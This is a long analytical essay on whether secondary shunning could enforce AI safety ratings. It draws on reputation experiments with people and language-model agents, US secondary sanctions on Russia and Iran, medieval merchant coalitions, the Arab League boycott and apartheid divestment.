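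| Model | Share of requests granted without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The bottom three results varied a lot between runs, and there were only five runs per model. The games were also short, and each agent acted as donor only four times.

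When the agents knew how many rounds the game would last, the models built for step-by-step reasoning mostly refused to help, even with gossip. Theory predicts this because nobody can punish a refusal in the last round, so agents have no reason to help then, and the same argument applies to each earlier round in turn. Some ordinary chat models still helped. The reasoning models also helped less when Zhu and colleagues told them to put less weight on future payoffs. Agents that refused to cooperate often noted that they would never meet the same partner again but overlooked that everyone else would hear about the refusal.

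Replacing the messages with a 0 or 1 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents were told what the numbers meant. Even then, several models did worse than with full messages. A rater that publishes only a letter grade might have a similar problem, since a reader can't tell from an F whether to stop buying from the developer, stop selling to it, or just be careful.

The agents coped fairly well with cheats. They gave less and less to an agent that always refused to give. In another test, two agents always refused, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the honest agents compared this gossip with their own experience, and so still earned more than the two cheats.

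But the experiment provides little evidence on whether agents would penalise those who help a cheat. Only the recipient reports on the donor, and a cheat who has just received help has no reason to complain. The agent that always refused sent no messages, so the others couldn't learn who was still giving to it. An unsafe developer wouldn't report its cloud provider either, so a secondary shunning scheme would need somebody else to do it.

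### Language models as raters

Wei and colleagues described three-player games to the language models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked whether each action deserved approval, repeating every question 50 times. When given only the basic facts, both models made judgments close to those of Image Scoring, approving of contributions and disapproving of refusals regardless of who the other players were.

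The models became more willing to approve of refusing when the researchers explained the common features of the leading eight, or said the aim was to sustain cooperation and resist free riders. The change was largest when both of the other players were bad. When exactly one was bad, the models approved of refusing less than half the time, although this situation matters most for stability in Wei and colleagues' theory.

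If a safety rater uses language models to sort through thousands of supply contracts, it shouldn't let them choose the assessment rule, judging by these results. A model that judged by Image Scoring would lower the cloud provider's rating for dropping the developer. The rater would have to write out the rule for each kind of case and check a sample of the verdicts by hand. Newer models may do better, but they would need the same test.

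### Agents that learn by trial and error

Other researchers use simpler programs that start with no knowledge of language or reputation and learn from their payoffs. In Wu and Silva's *Gossip Agents* (2026), each program rates the others it can see and averages its ratings with its neighbours'. One of the games is Harvest, in which apples grow back only if the players leave some on the trees. Wu and Silva found that how far ratings spread affects cooperation, and that spreading them made the Harvest players more peaceful and increased their rewards. But reputation feeds directly into the programs' rewards, so it affects them even if nobody shuns them. A cloud provider, by contrast, cares about its safety rating mainly because a bad one could lose it trade.

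In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) placed a single learning program among players who followed Simple Standing or Stern Judging, without changing the rewards. Whenever the best policy was to treat good and bad recipients differently, standard training methods produced programs that treated everyone the same. A decision affects the program's rewards only after other players have rated it, passed the rating on and changed how they behave, so it is hard to tell which decision caused which reward. A method that explicitly traced these effects earned 99% of what full cooperation would bring.

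Unlike these programs, companies can read the rule. But a company that had to work out for itself why it was losing contracts might well blame its prices or sales staff. The rater would therefore need to tell each company what it had done wrong and how to fix it.

### From the laboratory to companies

Most of the human participants played for a few euros or dollars. Higher stakes should make companies watch their own ratings more closely than a student would, but they also give companies more reason to hide a deal or challenge a rating. I don't think the experiments show which effect would be larger.

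The groups were also small. In Feinberg and colleagues' game, two votes could exclude a player, so each vote clearly mattered. One hospital chain among a cloud provider's several thousand customers has far less influence, so it has more reason to leave the shunning to the others.

Large companies' lack of anonymity probably helps the scheme. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* reports an experiment by Semmann and colleagues in which each player had two pseudonyms, only one of which carried over to a game where other people could reward a good reputation. Players contributed much more to the common fund under that pseudonym. Companies usually trade under names that follow them everywhere. A shell company is like the pseudonym that didn't carry over, so the result also suggests that firms would behave worse when they dealt through one.

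The most important difference is that companies make money from the deals they would have to refuse. Donors in Swakman and colleagues' experiment saved 200 points each time they turned somebody down, and players in Feinberg and colleagues' experiment could exclude a cheat without paying anything. The games in which players had to pay to punish are therefore a better guide to what companies would do.

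## Secondary sanctions by governments

Primary sanctions bar a country's own citizens and companies from dealing with a target, while secondary sanctions penalise foreigners who deal with the target, even if their own country allows it. Foreign banks that obey US secondary sanctions give up profitable business, so they resemble our cloud provider more closely than players in a laboratory game do.

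Suppose a bank in Dubai handles payments for a Russian company under US sanctions and also makes dollar payments for thousands of other customers. FREE Policy Briefs' *U.S. Sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil* explains that almost every dollar payment, even one between two Asian banks, passes through a correspondent bank in the United States, which holds accounts for foreign banks. If the US Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), cuts the Dubai bank off from those accounts, the bank can't move dollars for anyone. For almost any international bank, *V* then far exceeds *g*.

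American correspondent banks do the shunning and face penalties if they don't, so the Dubai bank's other customers don't have to do anything. OFAC can impose civil penalties on a strict liability basis, according to Xinhua's *U.S. imposes sanctions on shadow banking networks linked to Iran* (2026), so ignorance is no defence. The French bank BNP Paribas paid nearly $9 billion in 2014 for processing transactions for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban entities, according to a New York Times analysis in Deccan Herald.

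### European companies in Iran

In 2018 the United States withdrew from the agreement under which Iran had limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The European Union stayed in, and at that point nobody had found Iran in breach. Hilgenstock writes in *Why Europe Must Develop Extraterritorial Sanctions* that European companies left Iran anyway because they couldn't risk losing access to the US financial system. They enforced a policy that their own governments opposed, rather like Basu's subjects paying tribute to a king whom nobody wanted.

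The EU's blocking statute, which dates from 1996, forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions, makes foreign judgments based on those sanctions unenforceable in the EU, and lets companies sue for their losses. In early 2019, European governments also created INSTEX, a payment channel for legitimate trade with Iran. It was little used, and they dissolved it in 2023.

INSTEX could have let European manufacturers get paid for sales to Iran without using dollars, but the main problem was that Washington could still have penalised them for those sales by cutting them off from their American banks and customers. A separate payment channel protects only companies that can do without everything else the enforcer controls.

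US pressure can also work quickly. In December 2019 Congress required sanctions on anyone providing ships to lay the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline between Russia and Germany. Allseas, the Swiss-based company laying the pipes, left the project almost immediately. But the sanctions only delayed the pipeline's completion.

Sanctions by one government may still be weaker than sanctions coordinated with allies. *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage* (2021) finds that sanctions on Iran were most intense in 2011 and 2012, when several governments coordinated, rather than after 2018. This measure is based on newspaper coverage, so it may partly reflect press interest in the subject.

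### Executive Order 14114

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies banned many exports to Russia. These countries produce about 60% of the world's output, but China, India, Turkey and other large emerging economies didn't join them. Russian companies could therefore buy many of the banned goods in those economies.

In December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, threatening foreign banks with the loss of dollar access if they handled payments for Russian purchases of goods critical to the war, such as microelectronics and precision machinery. A Turkish bank that could freely process such a payment in November now risked its whole international business by doing so.

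Turkish exports to Russia fell by a third year on year in the first quarter of 2024, to $2.1 billion, according to the Financial Times' *Turkey's trade with Russia drops after US pressure* (2024). In January, exports of electronics and electrical equipment fell by 48.8% and machinery exports by 23.9%, according to bne IntelliNews' *Indications grow Turkey-Russia trade hit by tightened US sanctions*.

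The clearest sign for China was that banks were returning about 80% of payments in yuan, according to The Insider's *No turning around*. A company can try again through another bank, so this doesn't mean that 80% of the trade stopped. UAWire's *Turkey and China scale back trade with Russia amid sanction fears* reported that exports from both countries had fallen and that Russia accounts for only about 3% of China's market. A large Chinese bank therefore had little to gain from the Russian trade compared with what it could lose.

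The timing fits the threat well, but these simple before-and-after comparisons can't rule out other causes, such as a fall in Russian demand. Turkish exports of fresh fruit and vegetables to Russia also fell by 20.4% in January, although these goods have no military use. Either banks had become wary of Russian payments in general, or something besides the order was reducing trade.

Hilgenstock notes that the US took no enforcement action under the order for almost two years, because the threat was enough. This is the best outcome for any system of shunning, since nobody has to take on the burden of carrying out the penalty.

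### Small banks with little to lose

After large Chinese banks became cautious, Chinese companies moved their Russian payments to smaller banks with less exposure to the international financial system, or to underground channels, according to Radio Free Europe's *China In Eurasia Briefing*. Tom Keatinge, a financial crime researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, calls this a "burner bank strategy". If the US cuts off one of these banks, the damage to China's economy is small.

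Like a cloud provider's shell company, a burner bank has almost no other business to lose. But it isn't free to use. Hilgenstock thinks the order probably raised the price of war-critical goods dramatically, because Russian buyers had to pay more intermediaries. Secondary sanctions can therefore make trade more expensive even when they fail to stop it.

### Separating the threat from the ban

To estimate how much the secondary threat added to the export bans, we need to know what the bans did on their own. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the best measurement of this. It compares Russian imports of banned and permitted goods before and after the invasion, allowing for changes that affected a whole country or type of product.

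Russia's imports of banned goods from the countries that imposed the bans fell by 55% relative to other imports. Imports of the same goods from countries friendlier to Russia rose by nearly 150%, almost entirely because of rerouting. Overall, imports of banned goods fell by 27%. Banned and permitted imports had followed similar trends before the war, which makes it more likely that the bans caused the fall.

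But the data end in December 2023, the month of the executive order. The 27% therefore estimates what export bans achieved with little pressure on foreign banks, not what the order added. *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) uses data up to 2024 and also finds that direct EU exports fell sharply while China, India and Turkey expanded theirs, but it doesn't isolate the order's effect either.

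*To Comply or Not to Comply* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring the effect of the threat. It examines companies' shipping records from India, Pakistan, Vietnam and Mexico, none of which had joined the sanctions.

| Type of company in a neutral country | Change in exports of banned goods to Russia, relative to other goods |
|---|---|
| Subsidiary of a multinational from a sanctioning country | −34% |
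| Subsidiary of a multinational from another country | +6% |
| Domestic company | +36% |

The subsidiaries in the first row had to follow the rules of their home countries, so their behaviour mostly shows the reach of primary sanctions. Domestic companies more than replaced what these subsidiaries stopped selling. About 69% of the increase in domestic companies' exports came from rerouting, which means importing a product from a sanctioning country and exporting the same product to Russia.

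However, domestic companies that sold more of their exports to sanctioning countries reduced their sales of banned goods to Russia, while those that bought more of their supplies from sanctioning countries increased theirs. Li and colleagues suggest that the first group feared losing its customers, while the second could protect its supplies by importing through a proxy. If this carries over to AI, the threat of losing customers would deter a company more than the threat of losing supplies it could buy through a reseller.

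The causal evidence is fairly strong for the differences in the table, because Li and colleagues compared products within the same company and checked their results using export controls from before the war in Ukraine against countries such as Iran and Cuba. The evidence is weaker for the effect of fearing a secondary sanction, because nobody assigned companies their markets at random. A Pakistani company that sells mainly to Europe, for example, may also have European investors or a larger legal department.

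By late October 2025, the EU had sanctioned 526 tankers that carried Russian oil, Britain 519 and the US 215, but only 152 ships were on all three lists. Hilgenstock reports that US listings had more effect than European ones, and attributes this to the implicit threat against ports, insurers and buyers. The gap could partly reflect differences in the kinds of ships officials chose. Still, unlike the Turkish figures, this comparison holds the trade and the period fixed.

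Jiao and Wei, in *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, find that disrupting payments reduced Russia's trade with non-Western countries more than restricting goods did. Western trade sanctions did little to reduce that trade, and even diverted some trade to China and India. Two financial shocks did reduce it: the removal of Russian banks from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, and the departure of Western banks from Russia. The departures were also associated with a 48.8% fall in Russian imports from the West.

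Most of those Western banks left without being legally required to, because of risk, pressure from shareholders and customers, or moral objections. This is encouraging for voluntary schemes, but some banks may have left because they already expected their Russian clients' trade to shrink. They also left while governments were imposing widespread sanctions.

None of these studies finds that lost trade made Russia end its war, but Egorov and colleagues find that Russian companies that had relied on banned imports lost about 14% of their revenue. Secondary sanctions can isolate and weaken a target without changing its policy, and shunning could do the same to an unsafe AI developer.

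### Refusing more than the law requires

The fall in fruit exports may have been overcompliance, which means refusing permitted dealings for fear of a penalty. The evidence from oil is stronger. Executive Order 14114 didn't explicitly target energy, and the US wanted Russian oil to keep flowing so that petrol prices wouldn't rise. But sources told Reuters, in a report carried by Daily Sabah, that the order had complicated Turkish payments for Russian crude, and traders described similar problems with supplies to India.

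*Sanctions and Currencies in Global Credit* (Garofalo, Rosso and Vicquéry, 2025) measures overcompliance more carefully. In 2014, after Russia's invasion of Crimea, the US and the EU barred their banks from providing new finance to a small number of large Russian companies. Lending to other Russian companies remained legal until 2022. Yet banks headquartered in sanctioning countries cut their claims on Russia by 20% to 40% relative to other banks. Banks that had lent to Russia before the sanctions also pulled back from other emerging markets.

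Suppose a client brings a bank $1 million a year, and the bank would lose $10 billion if the client was a front for a sanctioned company. The bank should drop the client if the chance of this is more than one in 10,000. Few banks can be that sure about a new client in a distant country, and checking may cost more than the client is worth. Some banks have therefore cut ties with entire countries.

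Larger penalties lead banks to refuse more innocent clients. Our cloud provider, with 30 million dollars of other trade at stake, would drop a start-up worth 100,000 dollars a year if it saw more than a one in 300 chance that the start-up was secretly reselling computing power to the unsafe developer. A strong secondary penalty would thus hurt some small companies that had done nothing wrong. A rater could limit the damage by penalising only providers that knew about the resale or had ignored obvious signs, but a provider could then benefit from not checking its clients closely.

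Governments often exempt certain goods or services from sanctions to protect ordinary people, but companies may refuse to provide those too, as *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) explains. Companies also often keep their restrictions after a government lifts the sanctions. Former suppliers might similarly keep avoiding an AI developer after it fixed its safety problems, which would weaken the developer's reason to fix them.

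### Targets too large to punish

By 2025 the US had put more than 6,000 people and companies on its sanctions list over Russia's war, according to the New York Times analysis. Fewer than 30 were large companies based outside Russia, and only five of those were financial firms. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calls big Chinese banks nearly "unsanctionable". If the US cut one off, American companies would struggle to pay Chinese factories, and shortages could spread from electronics to medicines.

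The condition for deterring a dealer leaves out this cost to the enforcer. A Chinese bank that would lose far more from sanctions than it gains from Russian business may still take that business if it doesn't believe Washington would carry out the threat. A safety scheme would have the same difficulty with Nvidia or Amazon, because customers that shunned either company might hurt themselves more than they hurt it.

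Threats also lose force when nobody carries them out. The US has rarely imposed very large fines for sanctions violations since 2019, when Standard Chartered, a British bank, paid nearly $1 billion. Daniel Tannebaum, a former Treasury official, told the newspaper that companies "have forgotten some of the pain". Executive Order 14114 worked without enforcement partly because banks still remembered the earlier fines. A new safety rater would have no such record and might have to carry out its threat a few times before companies believed it.

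The problem came up again in 2026, when the US was at war with Iran. In late August the Treasury launched Operation Economic Outcast to make Iran's remaining trading partners cut their financial ties. About a week later, Amiri and Wilks (2026) wrote in *US issues sanctions on Turkish bank* that the threat had "fallen flat" because the administration was reluctant to penalise major trading partners and had turned to warnings and negotiations. The administration did impose sanctions on Golden Global, a Turkish bank. U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Sanctions Major Bank Helping Iran Evade Sanctions* also announced a penalty on VTB, but VTB is a Russian bank that had been under US sanctions since 2022, so a further penalty could do it little harm.

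The United States continued the campaign in November by sanctioning more than two dozen exchange houses, front companies and individuals. *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks* (Shalal, 2026) reports that the Treasury also identified nearly $15 billion of transactions between January 2025 and August 2026 that might be linked to Iran's hidden banking networks. Even the world's most powerful enforcer was still finding large-scale evasion after decades of sanctions on Iran.

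### Punishing a country instead of a company

In 2025 President Trump imposed a broader penalty, an extra tariff on Indian goods, because India was buying Russian oil. Hilgenstock cites an estimate that Indian companies had saved at least $17 billion on that oil since early 2022, and calculates that a 25% tariff could cost more than $22 billion a year. India at first kept buying the oil, although these figures suggest it would have been better off stopping.

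Hilgenstock suggests that the tariff may have been too low. Another likely reason is that exporters in other industries paid for the tariff, while Indian refiners kept the savings from cheap oil. The refiners therefore had no more reason than before to stop buying the oil unless their government made them.

In October 2025 the US imposed sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, which put their customers at direct risk of secondary sanctions. Several large Indian refiners planned to cut back. India's imports of Russian oil reached 1.855 million barrels a day in November and were projected to fall to between 600,000 and 650,000 in December. Part of that drop reflects stockpiling before the deadline, but the December figure would still have been the lowest in three years. Gunvor, a Swiss trading company, also withdrew its bid for Lukoil's foreign business.

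A safety scheme should probably follow the second approach and penalise the company that signs the contract with the unsafe developer. Penalising every company from the signatory's country would hurt many that had no say in the deal. The US, however, has kept the option of penalising whole countries. *China opposes 'secondary sanctions,' urges US to maintain stable trade ties* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a law signed on September 18, 2026 authorises tariffs of up to 100% on certain countries that import Russian oil or gas.

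### Laws against complying

China has also started to punish companies for obeying US sanctions. It buys about 90% of Iran's oil exports, according to a US alert described in CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions* (2026). Asia Times' *China invokes rules to blunt US sanctions on teapot refiners* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the US warned two unnamed Chinese banks about handling Iranian transactions and imposed sanctions on Hengli, a large refinery.

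On May 2, China's commerce ministry responded with its first order under blocking rules it adopted in 2021. The order forbids Chinese people and companies to recognise or comply with US sanctions on five refineries, and it also binds foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries and foreign nationals in China, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). Banks, traders and insurers now risk a US penalty if they serve the refineries and a Chinese one if they refuse.

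A blocking law makes it less profitable for a company to refuse a customer. Our cloud provider gains $20 million by refusing the developer, so if its home government fined it more than that for refusing, it would be better off dealing with the developer. The European statute failed because companies feared American penalties much more than European ones. China can make a stronger threat to companies that depend on its market.

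It isn't clear how strictly China will apply the order. Companies can ask for an exemption if complying would cause exceptional hardship (Fortune, 2026). Independent refiners depend less on US finance than large state-owned ones, and banks can settle in yuan, which American officials find harder to trace. Some of these companies might have ignored the US sanctions even without the order.

If a government decided that a foreign safety rating was unfair to one of its developers, it could pass a similar law. The rater might then have to either exempt that country's companies, which would give the developer a refuge, or penalise them for obeying their own law.

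The EU still objects to secondary sanctions in principle but has adopted milder versions. Since July 2025 it has been able to ban dealings with foreign banks that help Russia evade EU sanctions, and it has listed two regional Chinese banks. According to FREE Policy Briefs, the EU probably could not go much further, because its members have different interests and the euro is less widely used than the dollar.

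### Moving away from the dollar

Each time the United States uses the dollar as a threat, it gives people a reason to use something else. After the limited sanctions of 2014, the dollar's share of cross-border claims on Russia fell from about 65% to 25% by 2021, while the euro's share rose from roughly 20% to 45%. Garofalo and colleagues show that Russian companies outside the sanctions drove the increase in euro claims. These companies had no sanctions to evade, but dollar payments had become riskier for them because an American correspondent bank might refuse to process them.

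The study also estimates how much of this lending the US could influence. It counts a claim as under the control of the US and its allies if one of their banks holds it or if it is in dollars. The share of claims under their control fell from 97% in 2013 to 74% in 2021.

Switching from dollars to euros wasn't very expensive. Banks that lent in both currencies charged Russian borrowers about half a percentage point more for dollar loans than for similar euro loans, which was enough to move a lot of borrowing into euros.

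The 74% overstates what the US could do alone, because it includes euro loans by European banks, which the US can influence only with its allies' help or by threatening those banks' dollar business. But the estimate covers only Russia, where the risk of further sanctions was unusually high and total lending shrank, so it doesn't show that the dollar lost a similar share of lending worldwide. Jiao and Wei find that Russia's growing use of the yuan and other non-Western currencies further weakened the effect of financial sanctions after 2022.

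A safety scheme that relied on one scarce input could lose its power in the same way. If chip makers refused to supply badly rated developers and their partners, careful companies might also start buying from other suppliers in case they were later rated badly themselves.

### Why the threat works at all

Despite these limits, US secondary sanctions have repeatedly made companies give up profitable deals, partly because a single government makes the decision. One OFAC decision can cut the Dubai bank off from the dollar, so the bank doesn't have to guess whether two thirds of the market will join in, and the Treasury doesn't depend on thousands of customers leaving the bank on principle. The Treasury can also make exceptions, such as the one-year exemption Hungary obtained from the sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil. Governments can put this kind of pressure on AI developers too, as the Pentagon's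 action against Anthropic in 2026 illustrates.

Financial institutions around the world also use the same sanctions list. When OFAC adds a name, they load it into their databases at once and can block payments automatically. AI developers are graded on several scorecards with no agreed pass mark, so two cloud providers could read the same grades and reach opposite decisions.

A safety rater could publish a list as clear as OFAC's, and its members could agree to follow it. Finding a substitute for the dollar would be much harder. Advanced chips may come closest, since a developer can't train a leading model without them. But chip makers would lose sales each time the rater listed a large buyer, whereas the Treasury doesn't lose a customer when it bars a bank from the dollar.

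## Boycotts and trading bans without a state

Merchants or investors who boycott someone have to turn down deals one by one, since they can't cut the target off from the dollar. They also have to decide what to do about members of their group who keep trading with the target. Some groups have kept up boycotts for years, but the most famous seems to have done so without secondary shunning.

### The Maghribi traders

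In the eleventh century, Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa, known as the Maghribi traders, sent goods across the Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, might ship pepper to Sicily for an agent there to sell. The agent could keep some of the money and blame a bad market, and the merchant would have trouble finding out.

Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argued that the traders dealt with this problem by forming a coalition. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, sets out the rules Greif attributes to the coalition. Members hired only other members as agents and never hired anyone who had cheated a member. If a known cheat later traded on his own account, agents could cheat him without losing their own good reputations.

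That last rule goes further than Simple Standing, which excuses people only for refusing to help a cheat. But a merchant who hired a known cheat faced no penalty. Greif (2012) says explicitly in *The Maghribi traders* that nobody in his model would retaliate against such a merchant.

Merchants had their own reason to avoid known cheats, who were more expensive to employ. Suppose an agent could steal goods worth 60 dinars. His employer keeps him honest by paying him more than he could earn elsewhere. An agent with a good name expects ten more years of work, because other merchants will hire him if this job ends. If he stole, he would lose the extra pay for all ten years, so an extra 6 dinars a year is just enough to keep him honest. A known cheat can count only on his present job, which might last three years, so he would need an extra 20 dinars a year. The merchant therefore saves 14 dinars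 a year by hiring the agent with the good name.

So a merchant's gain from dealing with the offender, *g*, was usually negative, and unlike our cloud provider, he would refuse without being threatened. His incentive also depended on what he expected other merchants to do. If he expected them to keep hiring the cheat, the cheat would have as much to lose by cheating again as anyone else, and the merchant would have no reason to avoid him.

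### The dispute over the letters

Historians know about these traders mostly from the Cairo Geniza, a storeroom in a Fustat synagogue where people put old papers that might contain the name of God instead of throwing them away. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents about the traders, mainly letters between merchants and agents.

In one letter, Abūn ben Sadaqa, a Jerusalem trader accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money, complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters. In another, he wrote that nobody would go into business with him. He eventually cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network. The associate's shame is the nearest thing to secondary shunning in these cases, since he seems to have worried what people would think of him for staying in touch with Abūn.

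In another case, a merchant in Fustat accused his Tunisian agent, Yahya, of not handing over the money from a sale. People who owed Yahya money then refused to pay him. The accuser also threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west", especially Jerusalem, where many communities had representatives who could carry the news home. But the leader of North Africa's Jews reassured Yahya that people knew his accuser had made such claims before. Traders apparently judged accusers as well as agents, which would be a useful safeguard for any scheme that relied on reports from a developer's rivals.

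Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject Greif's theory. They argue that the traders used courts to enforce their agreements with agents, and that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They accept that some traders belonged to a network of trusted associates that helped enforce contracts, but find that it had no clear membership and didn't exclude outsiders. In their view, European merchants of the time combined reputation and law in much the same way.

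Greif replies that he never denied that the traders used courts, and he disputes his critics' reading of each case. For example, they took the word "court" in Abūn's letter to mean a court of law, but the original word, *majlis*, could mean any hall where people gathered. He also counts only four lawsuits about agents in all the secondary works they cite on this point. Greif's *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) had already reported that less than 1% of the documents' content concerns legal activity of any kind. By contrast, about 15% of the letters' content discusses how other traders behaved.

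I don't think counting lawsuits can settle this. Edwards and Ogilvie object that the surviving papers aren't a representative sample, and a court that people feared might have few cases to hear. A boycott threat that always worked would also leave little evidence. Greif therefore also looks for indirect signs, such as whom the traders hired. Muslims made up less than 2% of at least 550 known partners and agents, although Jews and Muslims often cooperated in other ways. His theory predicts that traders would rarely hire outsiders, because an outsider with no prospect of further work from the group has less to lose by cheating. Family ties and shared religion could have produced a similar hiring pattern.

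Later work has moved towards a position between the two. Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, accepts much of the criticism but finds that the business community did use its power as a group to enforce agreements, though not in the way Greif proposed. In a later book, which Bernstein quotes, Goldberg says there is no evidence that the community ever excluded a full merchant or could have done so. Greif told Bernstein that his theory doesn't require a complete boycott.

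Bernstein's own solution, based on about 200 letters, doesn't require a closed coalition. Traders in each port knew one another well, and a smaller number of ties connected the ports, so news could reach most of the people who needed it in a few steps. News of a dangerous developer might spread through the cloud industry in a similar way, but most cloud customers don't know one another, and a bank has little reason to write to a hospital chain about a cloud provider's other clients.

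The Maghribis are therefore fairly good evidence that a trader can lose business with people he never wronged when news of his misconduct spreads. They provide very little evidence about secondary shunning, since even Greif, the scholar most likely to argue that they practised it, says they did not. The group eventually lost its role in trade for reasons unrelated to cheating. According to Reason's *Trading on Reputation*, a new ruler of Egypt barred non-Muslims from trade with the Far East, and the Maghribis faded into the wider Jewish community.

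### Embargoes by merchant guilds

The Maghribis also organised an embargo against Sicily, whose ruler had charged them an extra tariff. Reason reports that he dropped the tariff after a year. An embargo is harder to keep up than a refusal to hire cheats, because traders must give up a market where they would otherwise make money.

*Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) argues that merchant guilds arose so that rulers could make believable promises to protect foreign merchants. A ruler wanted merchants to come, but once they had arrived he could seize their goods or let others rob them. He would lose little revenue if one merchant left in protest but a lot if all of them left together, so the threat of a joint embargo gave him a reason to keep his word.

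But an embargo also makes breaking it more profitable. When most merchants have left, goods become scarce, and the ruler will offer excellent terms to anyone who comes back. A shunned developer would likewise offer excellent terms to the last cloud provider willing to serve it. Greif and colleagues concluded that guilds needed a way to make their own members comply.

The Hanse, a league of mainly German trading towns, punished at least some towns that refused to join its boycotts. In 1284 its towns stopped shipping grain to Norway during a dispute over the treatment of their merchants. Bremen refused to take part, and the other towns shut its merchants out of their trading stations abroad. Norway depended on imported grain and gave way the next year, but Bremen didn't rejoin the league until 1358.

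That same year, the Hanse began an embargo against Bruges. It moved its trading station to Dordrecht and threatened to expel permanently any member town that kept trading with Bruges. Bruges tried to break the embargo by offering privileges to Kampen, which was outside the league, and to Cologne, a member. Kampen accepted and Cologne refused. Bruges came to terms in 1360.

Both towns could have profited from trading with Bruges, but only Cologne risked losing its place in the league's stations at London, Bergen and Novgorod. Their choices are what the condition *V* > *g* predicts, though two towns are too few to prove that this difference in risk explains them. Kampen's acceptance also shows how a target can get round an embargo by dealing with those who have no good standing to lose.

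The towns could also see who was breaking a boycott, because ships are hard to hide in a harbour and German merchants living at the trading stations could write home about who had arrived. A shipment of processors to a data centre would be easier to miss, and remote access to a data centre requires no shipment that others could observe.

Harbord and von der Fehr (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, dispute the need for punishment. In their version of the model, guilds could sustain efficient trade without internal enforcement as long as they could restrict membership. Bremen's exclusion fits either theory, since it punished a member and also reduced the number of towns entitled to the league's privileges. If Harbord and von der Fehr are right, an embargo can sometimes hold without secondary penalties. But a safety scheme could rely on restricted membership only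 if it could decide who may rent out computing power or sell chips.

### The Arab League's three tiers

The Arab League's boycott of Israel is the closest precedent for secondary shunning. Governments ran it, but none could force the others to comply, so they had many of the same problems as a private coalition.

The boycott dates from the mid-1940s and came to have three tiers. The primary boycott barred people in member countries from dealing with Israel. The secondary boycott penalised foreign companies that invested in Israel or otherwise helped its economy, and the tertiary boycott penalised companies that dealt with those on the secondary blacklist. In our example, the developer corresponds to Israel, the cloud provider to a carmaker with a factory there, and the bank to a company that supplies the carmaker.

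An office in Damascus kept the blacklist and sent companies questionnaires about their ties to Israel. Importers also often asked for certificates that a shipment contained nothing from Israel or from a blacklisted company. Companies had to supply much of the information used to enforce the boycott against them. A safety rater could similarly ask cloud providers to certify that they weren't serving a condemned developer, directly or through a reseller. Some providers would lie, but a false certificate would be easier to punish than a failure to disclose the business.

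Each government applied the blacklist as it saw fit, and many didn't enforce it against companies whose products they wanted. The threat of being blacklisted still kept most large Japanese carmakers out of Israel for decades. The main exception was Subaru, a smaller manufacturer with less to lose in Arab countries, which sold very well in Israel while its larger rivals were absent.

An uneven threat can be enough to keep a company out of a small market. Israelis bought about 113,000 new cars in 1994, so a manufacturer with a tenth of the market would have sold about 11,000 a year. Suppose it sold 100,000 a year in Arab countries at the same profit per car. It would do better to stay out of Israel if it expected to lose more than about 11% of those sales by entering.

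Enforcement of the Arab boycott of Israel weakened as peace talks advanced in the 1990s. Fershtman and Gandal report in *The effect of the Arab boycott on Israel* (1998) that all the major Japanese and Korean manufacturers then entered the Israeli market. Weaker enforcement may not be the only cause, because the prospect of peace may also have made Israel a more attractive market.

Fershtman and Gandal estimate that the end of the boycott was worth about $2,343 to each person who bought a new car in 1995. In an earlier version of the paper, they put the cost of a continued boycott at about $790 per buyer in 1994, or roughly $89 million in total. If sales in 1995 were similar to those in 1994, the $2,343 estimate implies a total of about $265 million. The difference suggests that such estimates are sensitive to the year and the method, but either total is a substantial loss in a single product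 market.

Ordinary car buyers bore this loss. The boycott didn't achieve its declared aim of destroying Israel's economy, and it was probably most effective between 1973 and 1979, when Arab oil producers could back it with the threat of an embargo. Oil-importing countries could replace Arab car customers more easily than Arab oil suppliers.

The coalition broke up when its members no longer agreed about how to treat Israel. Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979 and left the boycott. In 1994 the Gulf states gave up the secondary and tertiary tiers but kept the primary one. Continuing to refuse to deal with Israel themselves did them little further harm, but penalising foreign companies meant losing useful suppliers and annoying the United States, which had passed laws against cooperating with the boycott.

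### Selling shares to fight apartheid

Campaigners against apartheid, South Africa's system of racial segregation and white minority rule, also pressured third parties. They asked universities, pension funds and churches to sell their shares in companies that operated in South Africa. According to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*, about 150 educational institutions had done so by the end of the 1980s.

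In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) found that the boycott of South Africa had little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets. Part of their study measures how markets reacted to ten political events between March 1985 and October 1986, according to TIAS's *South Africa boycott was not as (financially) effective as perceived* (2008).

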